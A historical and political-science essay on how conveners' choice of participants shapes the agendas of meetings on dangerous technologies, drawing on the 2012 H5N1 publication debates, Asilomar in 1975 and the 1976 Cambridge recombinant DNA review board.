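# Who is invited to decide on catastrophic technology risks, and how the guest list shapes the agenda

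## How a guest list can affect what a meeting decides

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dangerous life-science research, recommended that two journals omit key details from two papers on laboratory-altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Two months later, 22 people invited by the World Health Organization (WHO) met in Geneva, discussed the same papers and favored publishing them in full, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

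Small, invitation-only meetings have long been part of efforts to control dangerous technologies. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed on conditions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. National leaders met between 2010 and 2016 about the security of nuclear material, and since 2015 researchers, companies and ministers have met about the risks of artificial intelligence. Each meeting had a convener, the person, body or government that called it and controlled the invitations. Participant selection is the rule and process by which the convener picks people. The convener usually also sets the scope, meaning the questions participants may discuss. There is never time for everything within the scope, and the agenda consists of the risks and remedies that participants actually discuss, write about and decide on.

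The two groups may have disagreed about the bird flu papers because different people were invited, but they also answered to different bodies, and the Geneva group had had several weeks to consider the American board's advice. A firmer conclusion requires knowing how a guest list could shape an agenda and what else could produce the same pattern.

### Inviting, attending, speaking, drafting, signing

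A guest list doesn't show who attended a meeting or what they were allowed to do there. Someone on the list may decline or fail to get a visa, and someone who attends may have a seat at the back and no right to speak. A participant's level of involvement is what they may do at the meeting, whether that is watch, speak, draft, vote or sign. A speaker can raise a risk, but the people who draft the closing text decide whether to include it, and they may have finished most of the text before anyone arrives. Signing the text commits the signer and lets others complain later if nothing happens.

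Someone can be at one of these levels without being at the others. For example, a minister can sign a text she did not help write, while the civil servant who wrote most of it does not sign. Companies, academics and civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as unions and charities) all attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, but the signatories of its declaration were 28 governments, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

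In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, the political scientist Archon Fung (2006) sorts the ways of taking part in government along three dimensions: who participates, how participants communicate and make decisions together, and how their discussion connects with policy or action. Participant selection covers only the first. Two meetings with identical guest lists could end up with different agendas because one takes votes and in the other the chair sums up. Anyone who credits a result to the guest list therefore has to check that the voting rule did not cause it.

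### Keeping a question from coming up

The idea that power lies partly in choosing what people argue about has its classic statements in American political science of the late 1950s and early 1960s. E. E. Schattschneider (1957) argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* that if Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does, because adding a contestant always alters the balance. So whoever can keep Harry out has a good deal of control over who wins. At the extreme, someone can confine a conflict so narrowly that everybody knows the balance of forces, and hence the result, beforehand.

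Three years later, Schattschneider (1960) made the point more generally in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of *The Semi-Sovereign People*, where he wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias". He meant that any standing arrangement for handling disputes suits some disputes better than others, much as the rules of football allow some kinds of violence and punish the rest. Some issues, he wrote, "are organized into politics while others are organized out". An issue can be organised out without anyone forbidding the argument, if no institution has the authority to take it up.

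Schattschneider offered this as a point of view on politics, and said outright that a point of view cannot be proved. He was also writing about parties, elections and legislatures, in a country where the losers of a private quarrel can draw more people in by appealing to public authority. People left out of a meeting can similarly draw others in by writing to the newspapers or holding a meeting of their own. Excluding them from the meeting therefore keeps them out of the dispute only if the dispute cannot be settled anywhere else.

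Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who had taken up a similar idea in 1962, called this omission "nondecision-making" in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). The term refers to limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A nondecision occurs, for example, when nobody proposes a ban because the people who want it are absent or see no point in speaking, whereas a committee that debates the ban and rejects it has made a decision.

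In a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale, the school administrators had real grievances but kept them to themselves. They did so because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody had shut the administrators out, so the case shows that people who are included can still stay silent because of who else is in the room. A convener who adds one critic to a group of enthusiasts may therefore make the guest list more varied without changing the agenda.

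A non-decision is hard to observe because it is something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz raised this objection themselves and answered that, although the non-event is invisible, one can observe the grievance and the rules and habits that suppress it. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger was not persuaded. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), he pointed out that nobody, including the concept's inventors, had done field research explicitly on it. He argued that the necessary data are hard or impossible to get, and that even the data one can collect give no basis for sensible conclusions. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes the concept for conflating covert control with a general bias.

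Wolfinger's objection is strong for a whole town, where the number of things that nobody raises is endless. An invited meeting is an easier case because it has a list of names, a programme and usually a closing text. Sometimes there is also an earlier letter or paper in which somebody had asked for the very thing that the participants did not discuss. The 1975 complaint is harder to answer, because a gap in an agenda looks the same whether the convener kept certain advocates away on purpose or invited the usual people out of habit.

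### Four routes from selection to agenda

A guest list could affect an agenda through what the participants know, what they stand to gain or lose, the need for their consent, or the need for someone to carry out the decision.

The most innocent way a guest list can affect a decision is through what the guests know. People raise the dangers they are familiar with, so a danger can go unmentioned without anyone acting in bad faith. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2012), in *The H5N1 Debate Needs Respectful Dialogue, Not “Education” or One-Sided Advocacy*, saw this in the Geneva meeting, which he described as mostly public health experts and flu scientists, with at most token representation of bioweapons, bioethics and laboratory safety. Members of the American board, by contrast, had written about the intent and capability of people who wish to do harm (Berns and Casadevall,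 2012, *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*). If knowledge is all that is missing, a good briefing paper can supply it without changing the guest list.

A briefing paper will do less to offset participants' interests. Someone whose career or budget depends on an activity has a reason to prefer any mitigation (a measure meant to lower a risk) that lets the activity continue. In Geneva the participants included the leaders of both research teams, the institute that had paid for the work and the editors of the two journals, and Sandman objected to leaving a question of values to "experts who have a horse in the race". Knowledge and interest are hard to separate, because the people who know a new technique best are usually the people who use it. In its notice of the meeting, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012), the WHO asked for people with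 "direct involvement or knowledge", as if the two went together. An interest does not determine a person's opinion, however. Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that had paid for the studies, was one of only two participants who did not support publishing them in full.

Consent matters most where a meeting works by consensus, since every participant then holds a veto. The convener has a reason to leave out anyone likely to block agreement or pull the discussion off its subject. But a veto can also affect a meeting without anybody using it. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the political theorist Carl Friedrich's term for this, the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will win every vote, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. In the same way, an organiser may drop a proposal weeks ahead because one invited government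 would refuse it, and outsiders then see a harmonious meeting. Leaving that government off the list would let the organiser restore the proposal, but the result would not bind the government most opposed to it.

According to Bachrach and Baratz, no decision has been made if the people who must comply with it ignore it. This gives the convener a reason to invite people who can act, and gives those present a reason to discuss what they can do themselves. Editors can delay a paper and laboratory heads can pause an experiment, but neither can pass a law. The Geneva group asked for a longer pause in the research and a delay before publication, both of which people in the room could carry out.

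A guest list can affect a decision in ways that work against each other. A critic may know things the other guests don't, but may also make consensus harder to reach. Including laboratory heads makes a pause easier to carry out, but it also brings their interests into the discussion.

### An invented example

Ten people meet to discuss an imaginary soil microbe that a laboratory has engineered to make fertiliser. Each person names three risks, and the meeting has time to discuss the five named most often.

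The convener then replaces three of the ten with a security analyst, a farmer and a trade unionist. Two of the three who leave had named a laboratory leak, contaminated products and a ban that stops useful research. The third had named a leak, illness among laboratory staff and a ban. The three newcomers all name deliberate misuse and ownership by a single company. For the remaining choice, the analyst names a leak, the farmer names spread into wild soils, and the unionist names illness among staff.

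| Risk | First ten people | Seven who stay | Three newcomers | New ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leak | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Illness among laboratory staff | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Spread into wild soils | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Contaminated products | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A ban that stops useful research | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberate misuse | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ownership by a single company | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

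The original group discusses the risks in the top five rows. The new group drops contaminated products and the ban and discusses misuse and ownership instead, even though seven of its ten members were in the original group and none of those seven has changed their mind.

Two members of the original group were worried about misuse from the start. Nobody argued against them, but too few people named misuse for it to reach the agenda, which makes this numerical example close to a non-decision. The three most widely shared worries stay on the agenda when the guests change. The guest list affects only the risks near the cut-off, and it would not change the list of topics if the meeting had time for all seven risks. Near the cut-off, replacing one person can be enough. Suppose the convener replaces just one of the two people who had named contaminated products with any of the newcomers. Contaminated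 products, the ban and misuse are then each named by three people and compete for two places, so whoever breaks ties decides which two are discussed.

Real participants argue, change their minds and care about some risks far more than others, and few meetings count how many people name each risk. The example shows only that replacing a few participants can change an agenda without persuading anyone.

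### The convener's purpose as a rival explanation

If the convener rules, before sending any invitations, that the meeting is about the safety of the microbe in laboratories and fields, and that misuse and ownership are outside its scope, only five risks remain. These are the same five that the original group discussed, so replacing three of the ten people does not change the list of topics.

Guests and agenda may also match because a convener with a fixed purpose chose a scope to suit that purpose and guests to suit the scope. The guest list is then a result of the purpose, not a cause of the agenda. Schattschneider partly makes this point in a line quoted in SMU's *Schattschneider Reading Questions*, which says that the person who settles the subject of a game also settles who may play. Participatory Methods' *Power*, a guide for people who study participation, defines "hidden power" as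 control over both who gets to the table and what gets on the agenda. If the same people control both, the two will vary together whether or not one causes the other. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that the organiser Matt Clifford explained the guest limit at Bletchley Park partly by the aim of a tightly focused summit, which suggests that the purpose shaped the guest list.

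The two explanations can both be partly true. A convener may choose guests carefully because guests affect agendas, in which case the convener's purpose comes first but the guest list still partly causes the agenda. The list is merely a symptom of that purpose only if different guests, given the same scope, would have produced the same agenda. Researchers can test that claim against evidence, at least roughly.

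In March 2012 the NSABB reviewed revised versions of the bird flu papers, backing one unanimously and the other by 12 to 6 (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Board member Michael Osterholm said the meeting's agenda and presenters were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Amy Patterson, the National Institutes of Health official through whom the board reported, replied that officials had not tried to steer it towards a "right answer"; there was "no 'right answer'", she said, as quoted in CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). Outsiders can infer little about the organisers' motives from these statements. The episode is more useful as a warning about who takes part, because the same board reached a different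 conclusion once it had different papers and speakers before it.

If a draft programme written before the invitations went out already contained the final agenda, that would be some evidence that the guests did not shape it. Publication dates are weaker evidence. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) records that the government published the scope of the Bletchley Park summit on 25 September 2023 and added the list of attendees on 31 October, but the organisers may have had names in mind long before they published any.

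Comparing meetings gives better evidence of whether the guest list affects the agenda. If one convener holds two meetings with the same scope but different guests, and the agenda changes, the guests probably contributed to the change. If the agenda changes with the scope while the guests stay the same, the convener's purpose is the more likely cause. Another kind of evidence is how a meeting responds when a participant raises something outside the scope. If the others take it up against the convener's wishes, the guest list had some influence of its own, but if the chair rules it out of order, the scope kept it off the agenda. The most informative cases would be changes to the list that the convener did not choose, such as a late refusal or a delegate whom another government insists on sending. The convener's purpose cannot explain those changes, so if the agenda shifts as well, the purpose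 is unlikely to be the full explanation.

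## Asilomar, 1973 to 1975: biologists choose biologists

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from bacteria. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues, postponed the *E. coli* step, and asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses.

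That meeting took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Pollack and two other scientists suggested names and Berg made the final choice, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who in 1975 became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. About 100 biomedical scientists came, all but one or two of them American, and the organisers made no effort to invite the press. The famous conference of February 1975, also at Asilomar, had a longer guest list and a far larger effect, but Berg chose the guests in much the same way.

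### From a half-hour discussion to a list of 150 names

In June 1973 researchers met in New Hampshire for the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private gathering whose organisers choose participants from the research abstracts that applicants submit. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms. Two participants then asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the dangers, and got half an hour on the last morning, when many people had gone home.

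Participants wanted to discuss the social implications as well as the hazards, according to Peterson's (2010) case study for teaching ethics to scientists, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. But in the letter they agreed to send to the National Academy of Sciences, they asked for a panel on the hazards. The scope had begun to narrow twenty months before the 1975 conference opened, when only researchers had taken part. Singer and Söll put the draft to everyone who had signed up. Support for sending it was strong, but only a slim majority wanted to publish it.

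When the Academy asked Singer who might lead such a panel, she suggested Berg. He picked six colleagues, among them David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. The seven met for one day in April 1974, and four more researchers, including Boyer, signed the letter that followed in July. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The letter also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" early in 1975.

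Those two words were already a rule for choosing participants, and the same letter set the scope as biological hazard. Nobody had yet drawn up a guest list, so the guests of 1975 can't have set the scope as a group. Eleven people with much the same training and interests had already set it.

The Academy sponsored the conference, and NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Berg chaired the organising committee, chose its other members with the Academy's approval and controlled the invitations, so in practice he was the convener. The committee met at MIT on 10 September 1974 and had a nearly complete programme by the end.

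Berg still wanted Europeans on the committee. In his letter inviting Sydney Brenner of Cambridge and Niels Jerne of Basel, he argued that a conference with international impact needed non-Americans to help produce its recommendations (quoted in Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Brenner accepted, but Jerne never took an active part. Berg evidently thought that people would more readily follow rules they had helped to write. The same argument would have applied to laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories, but the organisers invited no group to speak for either.

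Three working groups were to write papers before the conference: one on plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other), one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Richard Novick, who chaired the plasmid group, drew its members from a task force he already belonged to, which worked on naming plasmids. The other two chairs, Donald Brown and Aaron Shatkin, asked people they knew. The organisers gave some thought to conflicts of interest. They chose Shatkin partly because he understood tumour viruses but wasn't working on them, and so would seem open-minded.

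For the main list, Berg asked the committee and the three chairs for names, drew up a list of about 150 scientists and sent it back to them for comment. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues later wrote that they had invited people whom the session chairs had chosen, people who were doing or contemplating the research, and experts who could help to assess or deal with its hazards. They limited attendance to encourage frank discussion and did not seek official representatives of any agency.

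Money helped shape the list of foreign guests. By November Berg had listed possible guests from Western Europe, and he asked the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) how many it could pay for. More than half of the 35 Europeans who came were members of EMBO, which Cassata and de Chadarevian describe as a "club of self-appointed elite scientists".

The organisers looked for some variety within this circle. Novick wanted senior scientists who had spoken about the social consequences of the research. Researchers from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle attended because the organisers expected industrial production, with its larger volumes, to create the greatest hazards. The organisers also invited Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had complained in *Nature* that the 1974 letter was pompous. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they filed nothing until the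 conference ended.

Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Dworkin, one of the four lawyers, counts 82 American and 52 foreign scientists in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), not including the organisers and the Academy's staff. The organisers give a total of 155, including 21 from the news media. "Molecular biologist" is a loose label for some participants, since the list that Fredrickson reprints includes NIH administrators, a researcher from an agricultural station and the official in charge of environmental control at the National Cancer Institute. Dworkin estimated that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about 35 to one, and none of these counts would change that ratio much. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that there had been no ecologists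 with a global point of view.

### Beckwith, King and the open letter

The scientists most likely to ask whether the research should go ahead belonged to Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical researchers. The organisers invited one member, Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. He could not come and suggested a postdoctoral researcher from the same organisation, but the organisers refused because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of particular groups. They also considered Jonathan King, who studied the genetics of bacterial viruses at MIT and had taken public positions on social issues. Berg and Baltimore believed they had invited King, but he said they had not. The historian Sheldon Krimsky recorded both versions in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), which is Peterson's source.

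Dworkin, by contrast, writes that the organisers invited their opponents and that the opponents boycotted the meeting. He suggests they did so because attending would have lent moral authority to whatever statement the conference adopted, and they were probably too few to block it. Staying away left them free to attack the statement.

Krimsky's version has better support. Dworkin was an eyewitness to the proceedings, but he could see only that the critics were missing, not why. He was also the organisers' guest, and he thanks Berg and the lawyer Daniel Singer for arranging his attendance. A boycott also fits poorly with Beckwith's offer of a substitute. Perhaps the group decided to stay away after the refusal, in which case both accounts are partly right.

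On Wednesday, the third day, participants received copies of the *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, by Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues, with King among the contributors. The group wrote that decisions of this kind "must not be made without public participation", and did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until several proposals for involving the public had taken effect. Dworkin describes the dissenters as opposed to all recombinant DNA research, which goes further than the letter's demand.

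The conference held no formal discussion of the letter, and scientific talks took up the rest of the morning. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision, and Wolfinger's complaint about missing data does not apply, because the participants had the written proposal. The episode also suggests that expertise was not the only test for admission. The letter came from bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, the same kinds of scientist who filled the conference, and the organisers turned down Beckwith's substitute over rank and affiliation.

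### Weapons, human genes and a patent

Baltimore opened the conference by reminding participants that they had come to discuss the hazards of the research, not whether to do it or how to prevent its use in biological warfare. The organisers had also excluded human genetic engineering, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from artificial intelligence. People were already worried about both subjects. Grace lists fears about eugenics and the loss of reproductive freedom, and Peterson notes that the possible misuse of biology for weapons had concerned many people in the 1950s and 1960s.

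Leaving out weapons was easier to defend in 1975 than it seems now. Governments had recently agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and seemed to have dealt with the problem. But according to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Fredrickson's list includes five Soviet scientists. In the last minutes of the conference, a spokesman for the delegation said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

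The guest list had accidentally included people who knew about the danger that the meeting's scope left out. They had every reason to say nothing, and nobody was going to ask them. They would probably have kept the secret even if weapons had been on the programme, although an arms-control specialist might have asked how anyone would detect a breach of the treaty. It is uncertain how much harm the omission did. Grace reports Baltimore's view that natural organisms are still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and that worry about recombinant weapons probably drew attention away from the natural ones.

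Commercial interests were present at the conference, but participants hardly discussed them. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn a few weeks beforehand that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if the news had come out by then, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) treats commercialisation as one of the pivotal controversies that gene cloning raised in the 1970s, alongside public health. Berg, the convener, knew about the patent and most of his guests did not, which mattered more here than who was invited.

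### Containment to match the hazard

The participants discussed laboratory hazards in great detail. Peterson lists eleven that scientists were debating by 1973, including the spread of antibiotic resistance, new plant diseases, *E. coli* that made harmful proteins, and immune reactions to proteins from altered bacteria.

Novick's plasmid group proposed six classes of experiment. The lowest covered experiments where scientists knew the hazard to be insignificant and the organisms already exchanged genes in nature, and the highest covered those too dangerous to perform under any circumstances at the time. The eukaryote group adopted this scheme and added the rule of thumb that a recombinant is at least as dangerous as its most dangerous component. The virus group wrote only two pages. It wanted to apply the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses and expected most experiments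 to count as moderate risk.

Those rules relied on physical containment, which keeps an organism inside the laboratory. On Tuesday Brenner led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria, viruses and plasmids that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Afterwards some specialists in bacterial viruses stayed up late designing a safer carrier of DNA. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had declined to join the rest of the virus group and attached a page of his own, asking researchers to wait for such carriers before recombining DNA from animal viruses. A day later all eight members of the group signed an amended report that endorsed both kinds of containment. Lewis's dissent may have helped, though much of the conference was already moving the same way.

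Berg later said the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching safeguards to that risk. Participants no longer had to choose between a ban and no restrictions. The conference statement set out four levels of safeguards, each adding to the requirements of the one below.

| Containment | Examples of experiments | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
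| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that may produce aerosols |
| Moderate | Using DNA from primates, or purified DNA from viruses that do not cause cancer | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure below that outside; only weakened hosts and carriers of DNA |
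| High | Some work with highly dangerous organisms | Airlocks; showers and changes of clothes; filtered or incinerated exhaust air; rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

The participants also agreed that scientists should not yet perform some experiments, even in the best facilities available. These included large-scale experiments (ten litres or more of culture) with recombinants that might make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

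The head of a laboratory can arrange everything in the right-hand column, given money. This is to be expected from a room full of researchers, who tend to discuss measures they can carry out themselves. The measures they chose were not cheap, however. Refitting Berg's own laboratory had already cost tens of thousands of dollars, and high-containment laboratories were scarce.

The effect of selection is easier to see in what the participants knew. After Novick presented his group's report, Anderson asked which members had experience of handling organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly according to Fredrickson, that they had probably all had too little. Infectious disease specialists would have fitted the meeting's scope. A few people with medical training attended, including Anderson, but the organisers had recruited mainly from fields whose researchers wanted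 to use the new technique.

### The lawyers' evening

Dworkin writes that for most of three days, questions from the floor about public policy went unanswered, or the chair ruled them out of order and told the questioner to wait until Wednesday night. The one exception on the programme was a short talk on Monday by Harold Green, a Washington lawyer. Three more lawyers had twenty minutes each after dinner on Wednesday. Daniel Singer, who had arranged the panel, was vice president of a bioethics institute and the husband of Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers.

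Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised the participants for avoiding the policy questions and told them that the public and the government would insist on a say. Dworkin then explained that the scientists might be liable if their work injured anyone, and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. Lawyers would have found this elementary, but it struck the scientists, in Dworkin's words, as "novel, shocking, and frightening".

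The organisers wrote most of the conference statement later that night. On Thursday several of them told Dworkin that the session had had a major impact on their thinking and on the text. His account is direct testimony that four outsiders among some 150 people changed a result, but he is reporting what others said about his own talk, and he does not identify any passage that changed. Elsewhere in the same article he complains that the policy experts spoke too late to have much effect.

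Fredrickson, who used the conference tapes and interviewed participants, supports the main point. By his account, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the work themselves. Berg, too, told Grace that the non-scientists had been "very, very effective". The simplest reading is that the lawyers made the drafters more careful and more anxious to agree, but did not add a new risk to the agenda.

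The four outsiders may have had that effect because the organisers wanted it. One of the four, writing in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), recalled that their task was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if an organism escaped and did harm. Capron gave Michigan Public (2025) a similar account: if the scientists were not careful, people who knew less about the field and cared less about the scientists' enthusiasm for it would step in. A few outsiders did influence the result, but in a direction that suited the organisers, so the evening is much weaker evidence of what outsiders could have done with a message the organisers did not want.

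### Five drafters and a noon deadline

The participants received a statement of about 2,500 words at 8:30 on Thursday and had until noon to consider it. The organising committee had to report to the Academy but did not have to hold a vote. One organiser, quoted by Grace, recalled that the committee had decided against a vote "because we thought we would be voted down". When a participant asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred something more informal.

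Brenner then proposed testing the room's reaction to the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Most hands went up, and after that Berg allowed polls when they seemed useful. Participants proposed amendments so fast that Dworkin found it hard or impossible to write them down. When people asked for more discussion, the organisers reminded them of the deadline and assured them that the wording didn't have to be perfect, since this was not a legal document. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Just before lunch, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, Berg's colleague at Stanford, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson.

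Dworkin called the conference an "expert town meeting", after the town assemblies of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century New England. Townspeople there lived close together, felt a strong need to agree, and mostly ratified what their leaders, the selectmen, proposed. At Asilomar the participants shared rooms and meals for three days, and the organisers acted as selectmen. Dworkin admired the scientists' restraint but thought the expert town meeting was a poor model. It had only moral authority, whereas a real town could make law, and it considered only one side of a many-sided problem. Scientists who set the rules for scientists also invite the charge of being foxes guarding a chicken coop, which he thought was impossible to answer even when it was unfair.

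After the vote the organisers redrafted the text, using the discussion, the votes and written comments that arrived later. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, complained that the final report differed in important ways from the draft on which participants had voted. Novick wanted to publish his group's report in full, but the committee refused. Krimsky thought the committee feared giving an impression of disagreement. By then NIH's new advisory committee, meeting the day after the conference, had adopted the earlier version as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

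Level of involvement therefore mattered at least as much as attendance. The journalists could watch, the lawyers could speak, and well over a hundred scientists could vote, but only the organisers controlled the text, both before and after the vote. The lopsided vote does not prove that Berg had invited only people who agreed with him, since the drafters knew the field well and had expected to lose. Several guests disliked restrictions, and there was good reason to include them, because rules that Watson and Cohen ignored would have achieved little. The organisers had less need of critics who wanted more public control because, as Dworkin remarks, nobody had to fear that those critics would do the research more dangerously than the statement allowed.

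### The dispute over the narrow scope

Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that people often hold up Asilomar as an example of how science can regulate itself. Critics answer that the organisers got agreement by controlling the guest list and the agenda, though the critics differ over which came first. Krimsky starts with the guest list. In a passage that Grace quotes, he notes that most participants came from disciplines that stood to benefit from the research, few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. The organisers could have asked professional associations for nominations, or invited anyone to submit a paper on the risks. But Krimsky writes that opening up the process risked "losing control of the issues", which was the organisers' overriding concern. On this view, they restricted the guest list because they believed that who attended would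 affect the agenda.

Susan Wright, who wrote the history *Molecular Politics* (1994), calls the conference an inherently political event in an email that appears in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. She says it was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses. The dates fit her account. The 1974 letter had already asked NIH for an advisory committee, and NIH's director promised prompt action as soon as it came out, months before the invitations. Baltimore was open about part of the aim in 1974, when, according to the campaign site GMWatch, he described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". This evidence doesn't establish that the organisers left out weapons for Wright's reason rather than because they thought a treaty had settled the matter.

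Within months of the conference, MIT historian Charles Weiner began recording interviews with the participants. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a German-language study of his collection, he wanted to refute the myth of an objective, neutral science. The study also reports that historians now associate Asilomar with self-regulation and strategic secrecy.

Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow approach as necessary for agreement. Baltimore said the 1974 letter made strong recommendations only where they were "obvious enough that people would accept them", and a weaker one on a third kind of experiment whose dangers were harder to explain. Berg's remark about what turned the debate in 1975 also supports this view. A committee can assign an experiment to a containment level, but it has no such scale for deciding whether parents should choose their children's genes.

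This is a good argument, since the meeting lasted only three and a half days and even the narrow scope was nearly too much. But it does not explain why so few infectious disease specialists attended, or why the organisers did not approach occupational health groups, when both subjects were well within the scope. The scope was also lopsided. In the published *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the organisers predicted significant practical uses for the technique, so applications could count as a benefit even though participants could not discuss their misuse. The conference could also have recommended that another body take up the excluded questions, without burdening any laboratory. Dworkin doubted that a broader meeting would have reopened the basic question of whether to do the research. He thought the time for that question had passed, because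 by 1975 the technique existed and had excited people.

The two sides also disagree about how the conference affected public trust. Berg believed that scientists earned much of it by raising the alarm about their own work and letting reporters watch. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) similarly interprets the conference as an act of taking responsibility in front of witnesses. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that such self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has created distrust in the long run. The conference offers little evidence either way, because hardly anyone from the public attended. From 1976, however, groups with lay members judged the same experiments.

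## Other people judge the same risk, 1976 to 1982

Between 1976 and 1982, a board of city residents, a meeting of infection specialists and an enlarged federal committee each judged experiments like those discussed at Asilomar. Their conclusions give only a rough idea of how the choice of participants affects a decision, because researchers kept learning about the hazard during those years and the groups did not all answer the same question.

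### Cambridge: nine residents and a hundred hours

In February 1976 Harvard University ran a classified ad in a local newspaper in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a public meeting about renovating laboratory space. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the ad did not mention recombinant DNA, the research Harvard wanted the space for. The laboratory would work at P3, the second highest of the four levels of physical containment. Several Harvard biologists thought this unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read a newspaper article that followed, and the council held two crowded hearings. The scientists had made the kind of appeal to public authority that Schattschneider had described.

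In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, the highest level, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board.

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a City of Cambridge (1976) report. Some people had urged him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. He refused because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists. He refused that too, because scientists were divided and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and were still undecided. So he asked residents "from different walks of life" to serve.

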